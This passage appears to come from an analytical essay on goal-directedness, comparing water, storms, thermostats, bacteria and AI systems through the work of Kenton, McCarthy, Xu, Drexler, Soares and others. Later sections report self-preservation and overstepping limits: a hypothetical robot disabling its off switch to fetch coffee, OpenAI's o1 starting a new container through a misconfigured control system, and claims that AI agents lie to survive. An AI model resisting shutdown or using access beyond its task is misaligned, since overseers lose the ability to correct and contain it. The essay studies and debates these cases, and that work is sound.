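Flint counts a tree as an optimising system but not as a goal-directed agent, and he leaves open whether optimisation requires intentions. His idea of *retargetability* comes closer to separating water from systems with goals. A microscopic change to the robot's memory could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest, but no such change to a ball rolling on its own would make it end up in a different kind of place. Likewise, moving a raindrop a few centimetres across a ridge may send it to a different sea, but this changes its starting point and leaves the low places where they were.

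### If actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes another test, defining agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. A rock might happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

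Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose 75 per cent of the time and slides to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice changes so that the mouse slides the wrong way 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is still usually on the right, but the mouse now has a 70 per cent chance of getting it by choosing left. A mouse that wants the cheese will switch to choosing left once it has had enough trials to learn about the change. A mouse that merely has a habit of going right will not.

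We can test the trickle in this way by raising the ground at position 4 from height 1 to height 6. The planner no longer has any reason to cross the ridge, so it stays at height 3. The trickle does exactly what it did before. Water does flow the other way if we tilt the ground, but only because tilting changes the slope it is already on. Where a move would lead makes no difference to the water.

The test works even when there is too little behaviour to compress. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues' method of comparing agents with devices uses only what a system actually does, so it might count the rock as an agent. That method also works poorly for a single choice between two actions, because no description is much shorter than "it went right".

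But a thermostat fails the test too. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Kenton and colleagues therefore suggest applying the test to the thermostat together with the process that created it. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its designers together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues say much the same about AI systems trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error). The training process would produce different behaviour in a different environment, but a trained system that no longer learns generally wouldn't adapt.

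Sourbut (2022), in *Breaking Down Goal-Directed Behaviour*, gives a similar explanation for how something can seem to deliberate without any machinery for deliberating. The slow process that produced it did the equivalent of deliberating and left it with suitable reflexes. This explanation doesn't apply to water, because although a stream carves its own bed, where it carves depends on where it already flows, not on where a different bed would have taken it.

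### Where is the goal?

We can test a system by changing the system itself, as well as by changing the world around it. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 workshop paper, proposes tests based on such interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store information about a goal and keep it stable.

If someone turns a thermostat from 20 degrees to 18 and changes nothing else, the room settles at 18. Reversing the sign of the scores a chess program gives to positions should make it try to lose. A stream has no comparable setting, so we have to reshape the land to change where the water comes to rest.

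The lake is again a difficult case. If someone raises its outlet by a metre, the lake settles a metre higher, so the outlet seems to store a target level. One reply draws on Okasha, who thinks the most promising candidate for what systems with goals have in common is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to cause the behaviour. For example, a system might compare its actual state with this inner state and then reduce the difference. Water runs out of the lake at the outlet, but the outlet doesn't represent a level that anything compares with the lake's.

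Researchers have begun to look for representations like this in AI systems. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a language model that moves around a grid whose whole layout it can see. The researchers altered the grid without changing the task's difficulty, to check whether the model's behaviour stayed the same. They also used probes, which decode information from a network's internal activity, to look for the model's picture of the grid and its plans for several moves ahead. The probes help distinguish a model that isn't heading for the goal from one that is wrong about where the goal is. But Rajcic and Søgaard point out that looking inside a model doesn't remove the problem of granularity, because we still have to decide how finely to describe the goal we find.

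### Being wrong

The clearest thing water can't do may be to have the wrong idea. Suppose a lamp warms a thermostat's sensor to 22 degrees while the rest of the room is at 17. The heating stays off and the room gets colder. We would naturally say that the thermostat "thinks" the room is warm.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, defends this way of talking in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). His example is a simple thermostat, which he admitted choosing partly to provoke people. He gives it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. To allow for a faulty thermometer, we would also give it beliefs about the temperature.

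Ascribing beliefs to a machine can help people repair it. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house was too hot, he considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat was mistaken about the hot water. The fault turned out to be a stuck valve instead. He would even say that a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut still knows whether the room is too cold, because this helps explain what needs fixing.

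McCarthy also prefers the smallest of the sets of beliefs that explain a system's behaviour equally well, so he attributes none to a stone that doesn't change or do anything. Water moves, but we can explain its movement without attributing any beliefs to it.

Saying that the trickle at height 3 mistakenly "believes" it has reached the lowest ground already assumes that the water was looking for the lowest ground. The thermostat has a separate part that carries information about the room, and we can repair this part without changing the room or the heater. The water has no part that we could repair to make it continue to height 1.

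Barandiaran and Rama argue in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* that any explanation in terms of goals must allow for error. On their account, behaviour should start in relation to a goal, adjust to disturbances, and end appropriately, for instance because the system registers success or gives up. The trickle stops in the same way at height 3 as at height 1, so the way it stops doesn't mark one as a failure and the other as a success.

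McCarthy does give one reason for attributing beliefs that depends on computing time. Simulating a program and its surroundings might be a billion times too slow. He imagines robots living in the Game of Life that know its rule and its starting state. They can simulate their world, but never fast enough to catch up with the present. No method could predict every pattern in time, because a robot could use it to predict its own behaviour and then do something else, as in Lloyd's argument about deciders. McCarthy claims, without proof, that a successful robot would have to attribute purposes and beliefs to other robots.

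He may be right, but as with the weather, being slow to simulate isn't enough to make talk of purposes useful. Such talk would help the robots only because the others do act on something like beliefs and goals.

### Five systems compared

Storms and bacteria are harder to classify than water. A hurricane can keep spinning after a small disturbance, but it doesn't tend to reach any particular place.

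The biologist Ernst Mayr, whom Okasha discusses, thought that a bacterium's movement could have the goal of reaching an area with more oxygen. *E. coli* bacteria swim fairly straight while conditions are improving and turn at random more often when they aren't. They also swim towards some chemicals that resemble nutrients but can't be used as food, which looks like a mistake. If a nutrient became poisonous, a bacterium would probably keep swimming towards it, though natural selection might change how its descendants behave.

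| | Water | Storm | Thermostat | Bacterium | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds another route when blocked | Only by overflowing | No | No | Sometimes, by random turns | Yes |
| Corrects errors by feedback | Arguably, in a lake | Arguably, in keeping its shape | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reaches a small target despite disturbance | Weakly | Keeps its shape, but has no destination | Yes | Yes | Yes |
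| Adapts if its actions have different effects | No | No | Only with its designers | Mainly through evolution | Yes, if it searches using the new rules |
| Stores a goal | No | No | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Can be mistaken | No | No | Yes, according to McCarthy | Arguably | Yes |
| Is computationally irreducible | Not in smooth flow; unknown in turbulence | Probably, but unproved | No | Unknown | Unknown |

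The storm is the most likely of the five to be irreducible, but it does little better than water on the other tests. The thermostat does much better than both, although its behaviour is the easiest to predict. If turbulence is irreducible, a smooth stream could become irreducible just by speeding up, without doing any better or worse on the other tests.

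## Is it only a metaphor to say that a machine wants something?

A strong chess program passes almost every test that water fails, so it seems natural to say it wants to win. Some computer scientists think this is only a figure of speech, like Searle's remark that his lawn is thirsty. The dispute is mostly about AI, because some people predict what advanced AI systems will do by asking what those systems would want.

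### Wolfram and Yudkowsky on wanting

Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussed the question in November 2024 on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST). According to the outline in MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI threatens humanity's existence because it could develop goals that diverge from human values. Wolfram accepted that there were risks, but questioned whether AI systems would necessarily behave in the goal-directed way that Yudkowsky fears.

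About an hour and a half into their conversation, Yudkowsky and Wolfram discussed whether it is anthropomorphic to speak of an AI's motives. They later spent about twenty minutes on whether to explain an AI's behaviour by purpose or by mechanism. Wolfram first asked what "wanting" means, and only later talked about AI in terms of steering towards goals. In the blog post *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), a listener judges that the two found common ground by the fourth hour.

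The same post describes irreducibility as one of Wolfram's key concepts, which he returned to throughout. It also reports that he thinks the universe is smarter than he is. If he means that the universe does more computation than he does, we can't infer from this whether it wants anything.

Irreducibility could also affect AI risk, because to steer the world towards an outcome, a machine usually has to predict roughly what its actions will lead to. Where the world is irreducible, it can't do this much faster than events unfold, so even a very intelligent machine might achieve less than we would expect. But it doesn't need to predict everything. A thermostat can control a room's temperature without predicting the path of each molecule, because it responds to the temperature as it changes. We also can't tell whether a system has a goal from a limit on how well it can pursue one.

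In an exchange quoted in *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*, the interviewer Joe Walker suggested that irreducibility must make a mathematical definition of alignment impossible. Wolfram agreed that there is no mathematical definition of what we want AIs to be like, but his reason was that people disagree about it. If someone proposes that AIs should be like people, others object that people have all kinds of problems, and that AIs should be like what people aspire to be. People would disagree about this even if every AI were easy to predict.

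### Can a theory that mentions wants be objective?

*Theories With Mentalistic Atoms Are As Validly Called Theories*, a reply to the conversation, argues that Wolfram underestimates AI risk because he assumes that only theories without mental terms can be valid. It quotes his doubts that there is a single index of intelligence and his remark that "ethics is not a scientific field".

According to the reply, we constantly predict what other people will do by asking what we would do in their place. For example, Aaron wants to keep rivals away from Becca at a gathering. He knows that Darrell is gay, imagines himself in Darrell's position, and concludes that he doesn't need to worry about him. Aaron knows nothing about Darrell's neurons, but his conclusion is either right or wrong, and other people could reach it independently.

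This seems right about people, but a mental explanation isn't true just because people agree on it. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that people long thought "Thor is angry and throwing lightning bolts" was a great explanation of thunderstorms. We have to test a theory that mentions wants by its predictions, just as we would test one that mentions pressure and charge.

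Aaron's method also works because Darrell is much like him. Even according to the reply, we can't model a superintelligence very well as a copy of ourselves, so the argument for AI has to be different. It is that certain things, such as resources, would be useful to a system with almost any goal.

The reply may also misjudge Wolfram. He has long accepted explanations in terms of purpose, even for a ball rolling downhill, but he doubts that any further fact makes one of these explanations true.

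### Prediction, mechanism and experience

Someone who says a chess program wants to win could mean that we can predict its play well by assuming it does. They could also mean that something inside the program represents winning and directs its moves, or that the program feels something, such as eagerness.

These claims are independent. A machine that looked up its moves in a complete table of good replies would play as though it wanted to win, without containing anything that represents winning. A completely paralysed person can long for a drink without doing anything that would let us predict it.

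People often treat evidence of how a machine behaves as evidence of what it wants. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told an audience at Davos that AI agents can acquire "the will to survive" and have already learned to lie. If an AI system lies to avoid being switched off, that is evidence of how it behaves in that situation. Showing that it has a lasting drive to survive would take more evidence, and showing that it minds being switched off would take more still.

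The opposite mistake is to deny that a system wants anything because it has no feelings. *What Do LLMs Want?*, a blog post about a study of large language models (LLMs) by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, quotes the study's opening sentence, "LLMs don't actually want anything: they aren't sentient." Lacking sentience rules out wanting only if wanting requires experience. The researchers then gave models simple economic tasks, such as dividing a pot of money or choosing between a bad job now and a better one later. They concluded that the models have "behavioral tendencies", which could be useful for prediction whether or not the models feel anything.

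### Fortnow's objection

Fortnow writes at Computational Complexity that treating computational systems as agents "substitutes metaphor for mechanism". He objects partly to how Yudkowsky and Soares argue. As he reads them, they say in their third chapter that an AI has no desires of its own but that we can reason as though it did, and in the following chapters they treat a superintelligence as though it has preferences and acts in its own interest.

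The danger he describes is real, because a metaphor can lead us to conclusions nobody has argued for. If someone says that an antivirus program hates viruses, we can safely predict that it will delete them, but not that it will hold a grudge against whoever wrote them. Similarly, if we say that an AI wants to finish a task, we can't infer that it resents interruptions.

Fortnow also says that any goal-oriented behaviour we see in AI is "a property of its training" and not evidence of independent agency. But behaviour that comes from training can still be directed at a goal. A sheepdog herds sheep because of its breeding and training, and it is still trying to get them into the pen. One of Fortnow's readers asks why he is so sure that humans have a special independent agency, and suggests that what looks like following instructions at a low level could count as agency at a higher one.

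We can also describe a machine in terms of both its purpose and its mechanism. Engineers can know every instruction in a chess program and still find it useful to say that the program is defending its king. Fortnow would be right if talk of goals were meant to replace an explanation of how the program works.

### Steering without feelings

In *Resources for Chapter 3*, another part of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares use "wants" to mean that an AI reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. They leave open whether it also has human-style desires or feelings. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, likewise describe agency without mentioning feelings, as the capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents.

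The supplement uses curiosity to explain how a system could do without feelings. People investigate odd things partly because they feel curious, but a machine could calculate whether more information is worth the effort of getting it. Suppose that digging up a discoloured patch of ground takes one unit of effort and has a 2 per cent chance of turning up treasure worth 100 units. Digging then yields two units on average, or one after subtracting the effort, so a machine that does the sum will dig. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that pain began as a reflex, like a thermostat's, that pulled a limb away from harm. A machine can learn from failure by changing its predictions, without feeling pain.

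They also imagine an AI that cares only about making titanium cubes. If we offer to make it capable of happiness, it correctly predicts that it would enjoy being happy and never want to change back. But it also predicts that it would spend some of its resources on happiness and make fewer cubes, so it refuses. It chooses based on how many cubes it expects, so the prospect of happiness gives it no reason to accept.

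These examples show that a system can steer without feelings, but they don't show that AI systems have none. According to the source, Stockfish is neither happy nor sad, and nobody built pleasure or pain into it. We can't draw the same conclusion so easily about a language model, because nobody designed its internal mechanisms one by one.

Their definition only partly answers Fortnow's charge. It makes "the AI wants X" more than a metaphor, because observers can check the claim against the AI's behaviour. But they still need evidence that a particular system steers in this way and will continue to do so in new circumstances.

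### What training selects for

The engineer Eric Drexler (2025) argues in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that we shouldn't expect AI systems to want things as animals do. He starts from the principle that "what selects determines what survives". Evolution selects whole organisms, so animals have the abilities that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Training adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors on a task, and nothing in this process rewards the network for continuing to exist.

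The current version of his post, *The Resource Frame*, lists things that are necessary for organisms but optional for AI. An animal must act to survive, whereas an AI system can persist without acting and respond without initiating anything. Death ends an animal's contribution to evolution, but people can start a copy of a model whenever they need one.

Drexler adds that it is often unclear what would be trying to survive. A single application may use dozens of models for brief tasks, and separate copies of a system can share what each has learned, so the knowledge persists even though no individual system does.

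This is a good reason not to assume that AI has a survival instinct, but it doesn't show that AI wants nothing. Drexler compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals, which people select for usefulness, and dogs clearly want things. He could reply that dogs inherited many of their wants from wild ancestors. Language models have no such ancestors, but he accepts that they learn from text written by people who value their lives and pursue power. He expects models to reproduce these patterns in some contexts, but claims that the patterns are easier to modify than an animal's basic drives.

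In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry follows Drexler in distinguishing two uses of the word "goal". An evolved creature's goals are drives that belong to a coherent self and hold in every context, while a digital system's goals are narrow targets that depend on context. Boudry says current AI systems would stay idle forever if nobody asked them anything.

A chess program's inactivity between games doesn't show whether it has a goal during a game. Drexler says that a system trained to win a game isn't trained to want to play often, or at all. People can also want to win a game without wanting to play another. If we reserve "want" for permanent drives, AI systems may have no wants, but they could still have goals in the sense of outcomes that help explain what they do.

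### Surviving to fetch the coffee

On the podcast Making Sense, Soares says that an AI doesn't need a survival instinct to realise that it can't fetch the coffee when it's dead. Suppose a robot calculates that it has a 70 per cent chance of delivering the coffee if it leaves its off switch alone, and 95 per cent if it disables the switch. If it always does whatever makes delivery most likely, it will disable the switch, even if nothing in its training rewarded survival.

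Drexler objects that this kind of argument assumes the system acts on a final goal instead of only reasoning about one. A planning program could work out the same two figures and show them to a person, who would then decide. He proposes organising powerful AI this way. Some models would suggest plans and others would evaluate them. People would make the decisions, and further models would carry out tasks with limited authority and resources.

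Drexler and Soares both accept that a system pursuing a final goal may have reasons to preserve itself. They disagree more about whether very capable AI has to pursue goals of its own.

In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares argues that AIs need to pursue some targets robustly to do well on long tasks, though not necessarily the targets their makers had in mind. Early humans wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and in their environment, pursuing these led to having many descendants. The invention of birth control showed that humans did not want to spread their genes, though aliens watching early humans might have concluded that they did.

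At the time, Soares agreed that language models didn't seem to have preferences that stayed coherent over time unless a prompt or surrounding software tried to give them some. One critic in the discussion of his post said that he could make plans for destroying the world without wanting to destroy it. The reply was that this changed the question, which was whether anyone can do such things without wanting anything at all; someone who makes the plan to win an argument, for example, still wants to win it.

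Soares's claim may be true only by definition. If wanting something just means pursuing it robustly, then a system that robustly completes long tasks wants something. Knowing what the system will pursue in conditions unlike those of its training would be more informative, but the birth control example shows how hard this is to infer from past success.

A 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model gives a better idea of what robust pursuit looks like. The model was supposed to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but OpenAI reported that a fault had stopped the program from starting in its container, a kind of isolated virtual computer. The model found a misconfigured control system and used it to start a new copy of the container with an instruction to print the text. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, also from the book's supplement, points out that OpenAI had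 trained the model to solve puzzles well in general, not to hack.

Like Romeo climbing the wall in James's example, the model found another route when the usual one was blocked. That is a reason to predict its behaviour from a goal, at least within the task. It doesn't show whether the model had a mechanism for comparing plans or a large collection of learned habits, such as looking for another connection when the first one fails.

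### Does it matter what happens inside?

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, Mark Xu distinguishes two ways a system could be goal-directed. It is *behaviourally* goal-directed if goals explain its behaviour better than other accounts do. It is *mechanistically* goal-directed if we can separate its internal workings into a goal and a process that pursues that goal.

He explains the difference with two kinds of simple machine that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. A deterministic machine has exactly one next state for each symbol it reads. A non-deterministic machine can have several, and it accepts a string if any permitted sequence of moves ends in an accepting state.

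For example, suppose a machine has to accept strings of 0s and 1s whose tenth digit from the end is 1, with no advance information about where a string will end. A deterministic machine has to keep track of the last ten digits, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. A non-deterministic one needs only 11, because whenever it reads a 1, it can either carry on as before or start counting the nine digits that should follow.

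Both machines accept the same strings, so nobody can tell them apart by their answers. Xu would say that each is behaviourally non-deterministic to the extent that a non-deterministic description of it is simpler, whatever is inside it. Only the one with 11 states is mechanistically non-deterministic. In the same way, a system could be easy to describe in terms of a goal without having a part that stores one.

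Xu conjectures that the two kinds of goal-directedness tend to occur together when goals are complicated and environments are varied enough. He leaves open how far a system could get with a "grab-bag" of rules of thumb, and how much earlier optimisation those rules could store.

Adam Shimi, whose review of the literature Xu draws on, takes the behavioural side. Xu had said that a maze-solving program could use either good rules of thumb or depth-first search, which explores one passage as far as possible and backs up at dead ends. Shimi replies that these two programs would behave alike only in the mazes used for training or testing. He thinks that if two systems did behave alike in all situations, their internal differences would be irrelevant.

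For example, a program that follows the simple rule of keeping the wall on its right will reach the cheese wherever it is in a maze of narrow passages without loops, and so will depth-first search. If the cheese is in the middle of a large open room, the wall-follower circles the edge forever, while depth-first search eventually finds the cheese.

Other researchers define goals by what happens inside a system, and Shimi cites Richard Ngo's account of goal-directed agency as an example. The practical case for looking inside is strong, because nobody can test a system in every situation. After watching a few games, we might struggle to tell whether we were facing the full AlphaGo program, which searches ahead, or its network playing alone. But if we knew which it was, we could better predict how it would handle an unusual position, or whether it would improve with more time.

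Shimi can accept all of this and say that a system's internal workings are evidence about its behaviour, not part of what makes it goal-directed. That seems reasonable if we attribute goals only to predict behaviour, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a goal exists as part of the mechanism. The case of two large systems that behave identically in every situation but work very differently inside is probably too far-fetched to settle the matter.

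Irreducibility doesn't decide between these views either. Even if we could learn a chess program's next move only by running it, we could still reverse the scores it gives to positions to check whether those scores store its goal.

### Evidence from language models

In 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested how fully language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic use their abilities to pursue a goal given by a user. The tasks required the models to gather information, reason and carry out plans. The researchers used smaller tasks to estimate each ability separately.

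For example, suppose a model's separate abilities should let it build a tower 50 centimetres high, and choosing blocks at random gives 30 centimetres. If the model builds a tower of 40 centimetres, it has made half the improvement it was capable of. Most of the models weren't fully goal-directed by this kind of measure, and prompts intended to motivate them made only a moderate difference. We would have overestimated their results if we had assumed they would do everything they could to reach the goal. Newer models may do better.

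These tests measure how well a model pursues a goal in its instructions, so they don't show that the model has a goal of its own. If we tell a language model to lose a game instead of win it, its behaviour may change completely. We could therefore attribute the goal to the model and its instructions together, much as Kenton and colleagues attribute agency to a thermostat and its designers. To find a goal that belongs to the model alone, researchers would have to vary the instructions and see what the model still pursues.

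The probes in the grid experiment described earlier were meant to decode a language model's picture of the grid and its plans. If a probe can decode the target's position, the model contains that information but might not use it to choose its moves. A stronger test would alter the model's representation of the target while leaving the actual grid unchanged. If the model then headed for the wrong square, that would be good evidence that the representation directs its behaviour.

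Even that result wouldn't show that the model feels anything when it reaches the target. A model's descriptions of itself are also weak evidence, because it has learned from people who describe their hopes and fears, and could produce similar descriptions without having either. Drexler doesn't rule out that such mimicry could one day lead to real hopes and fears, and says that this would raise questions about the welfare of AI systems.
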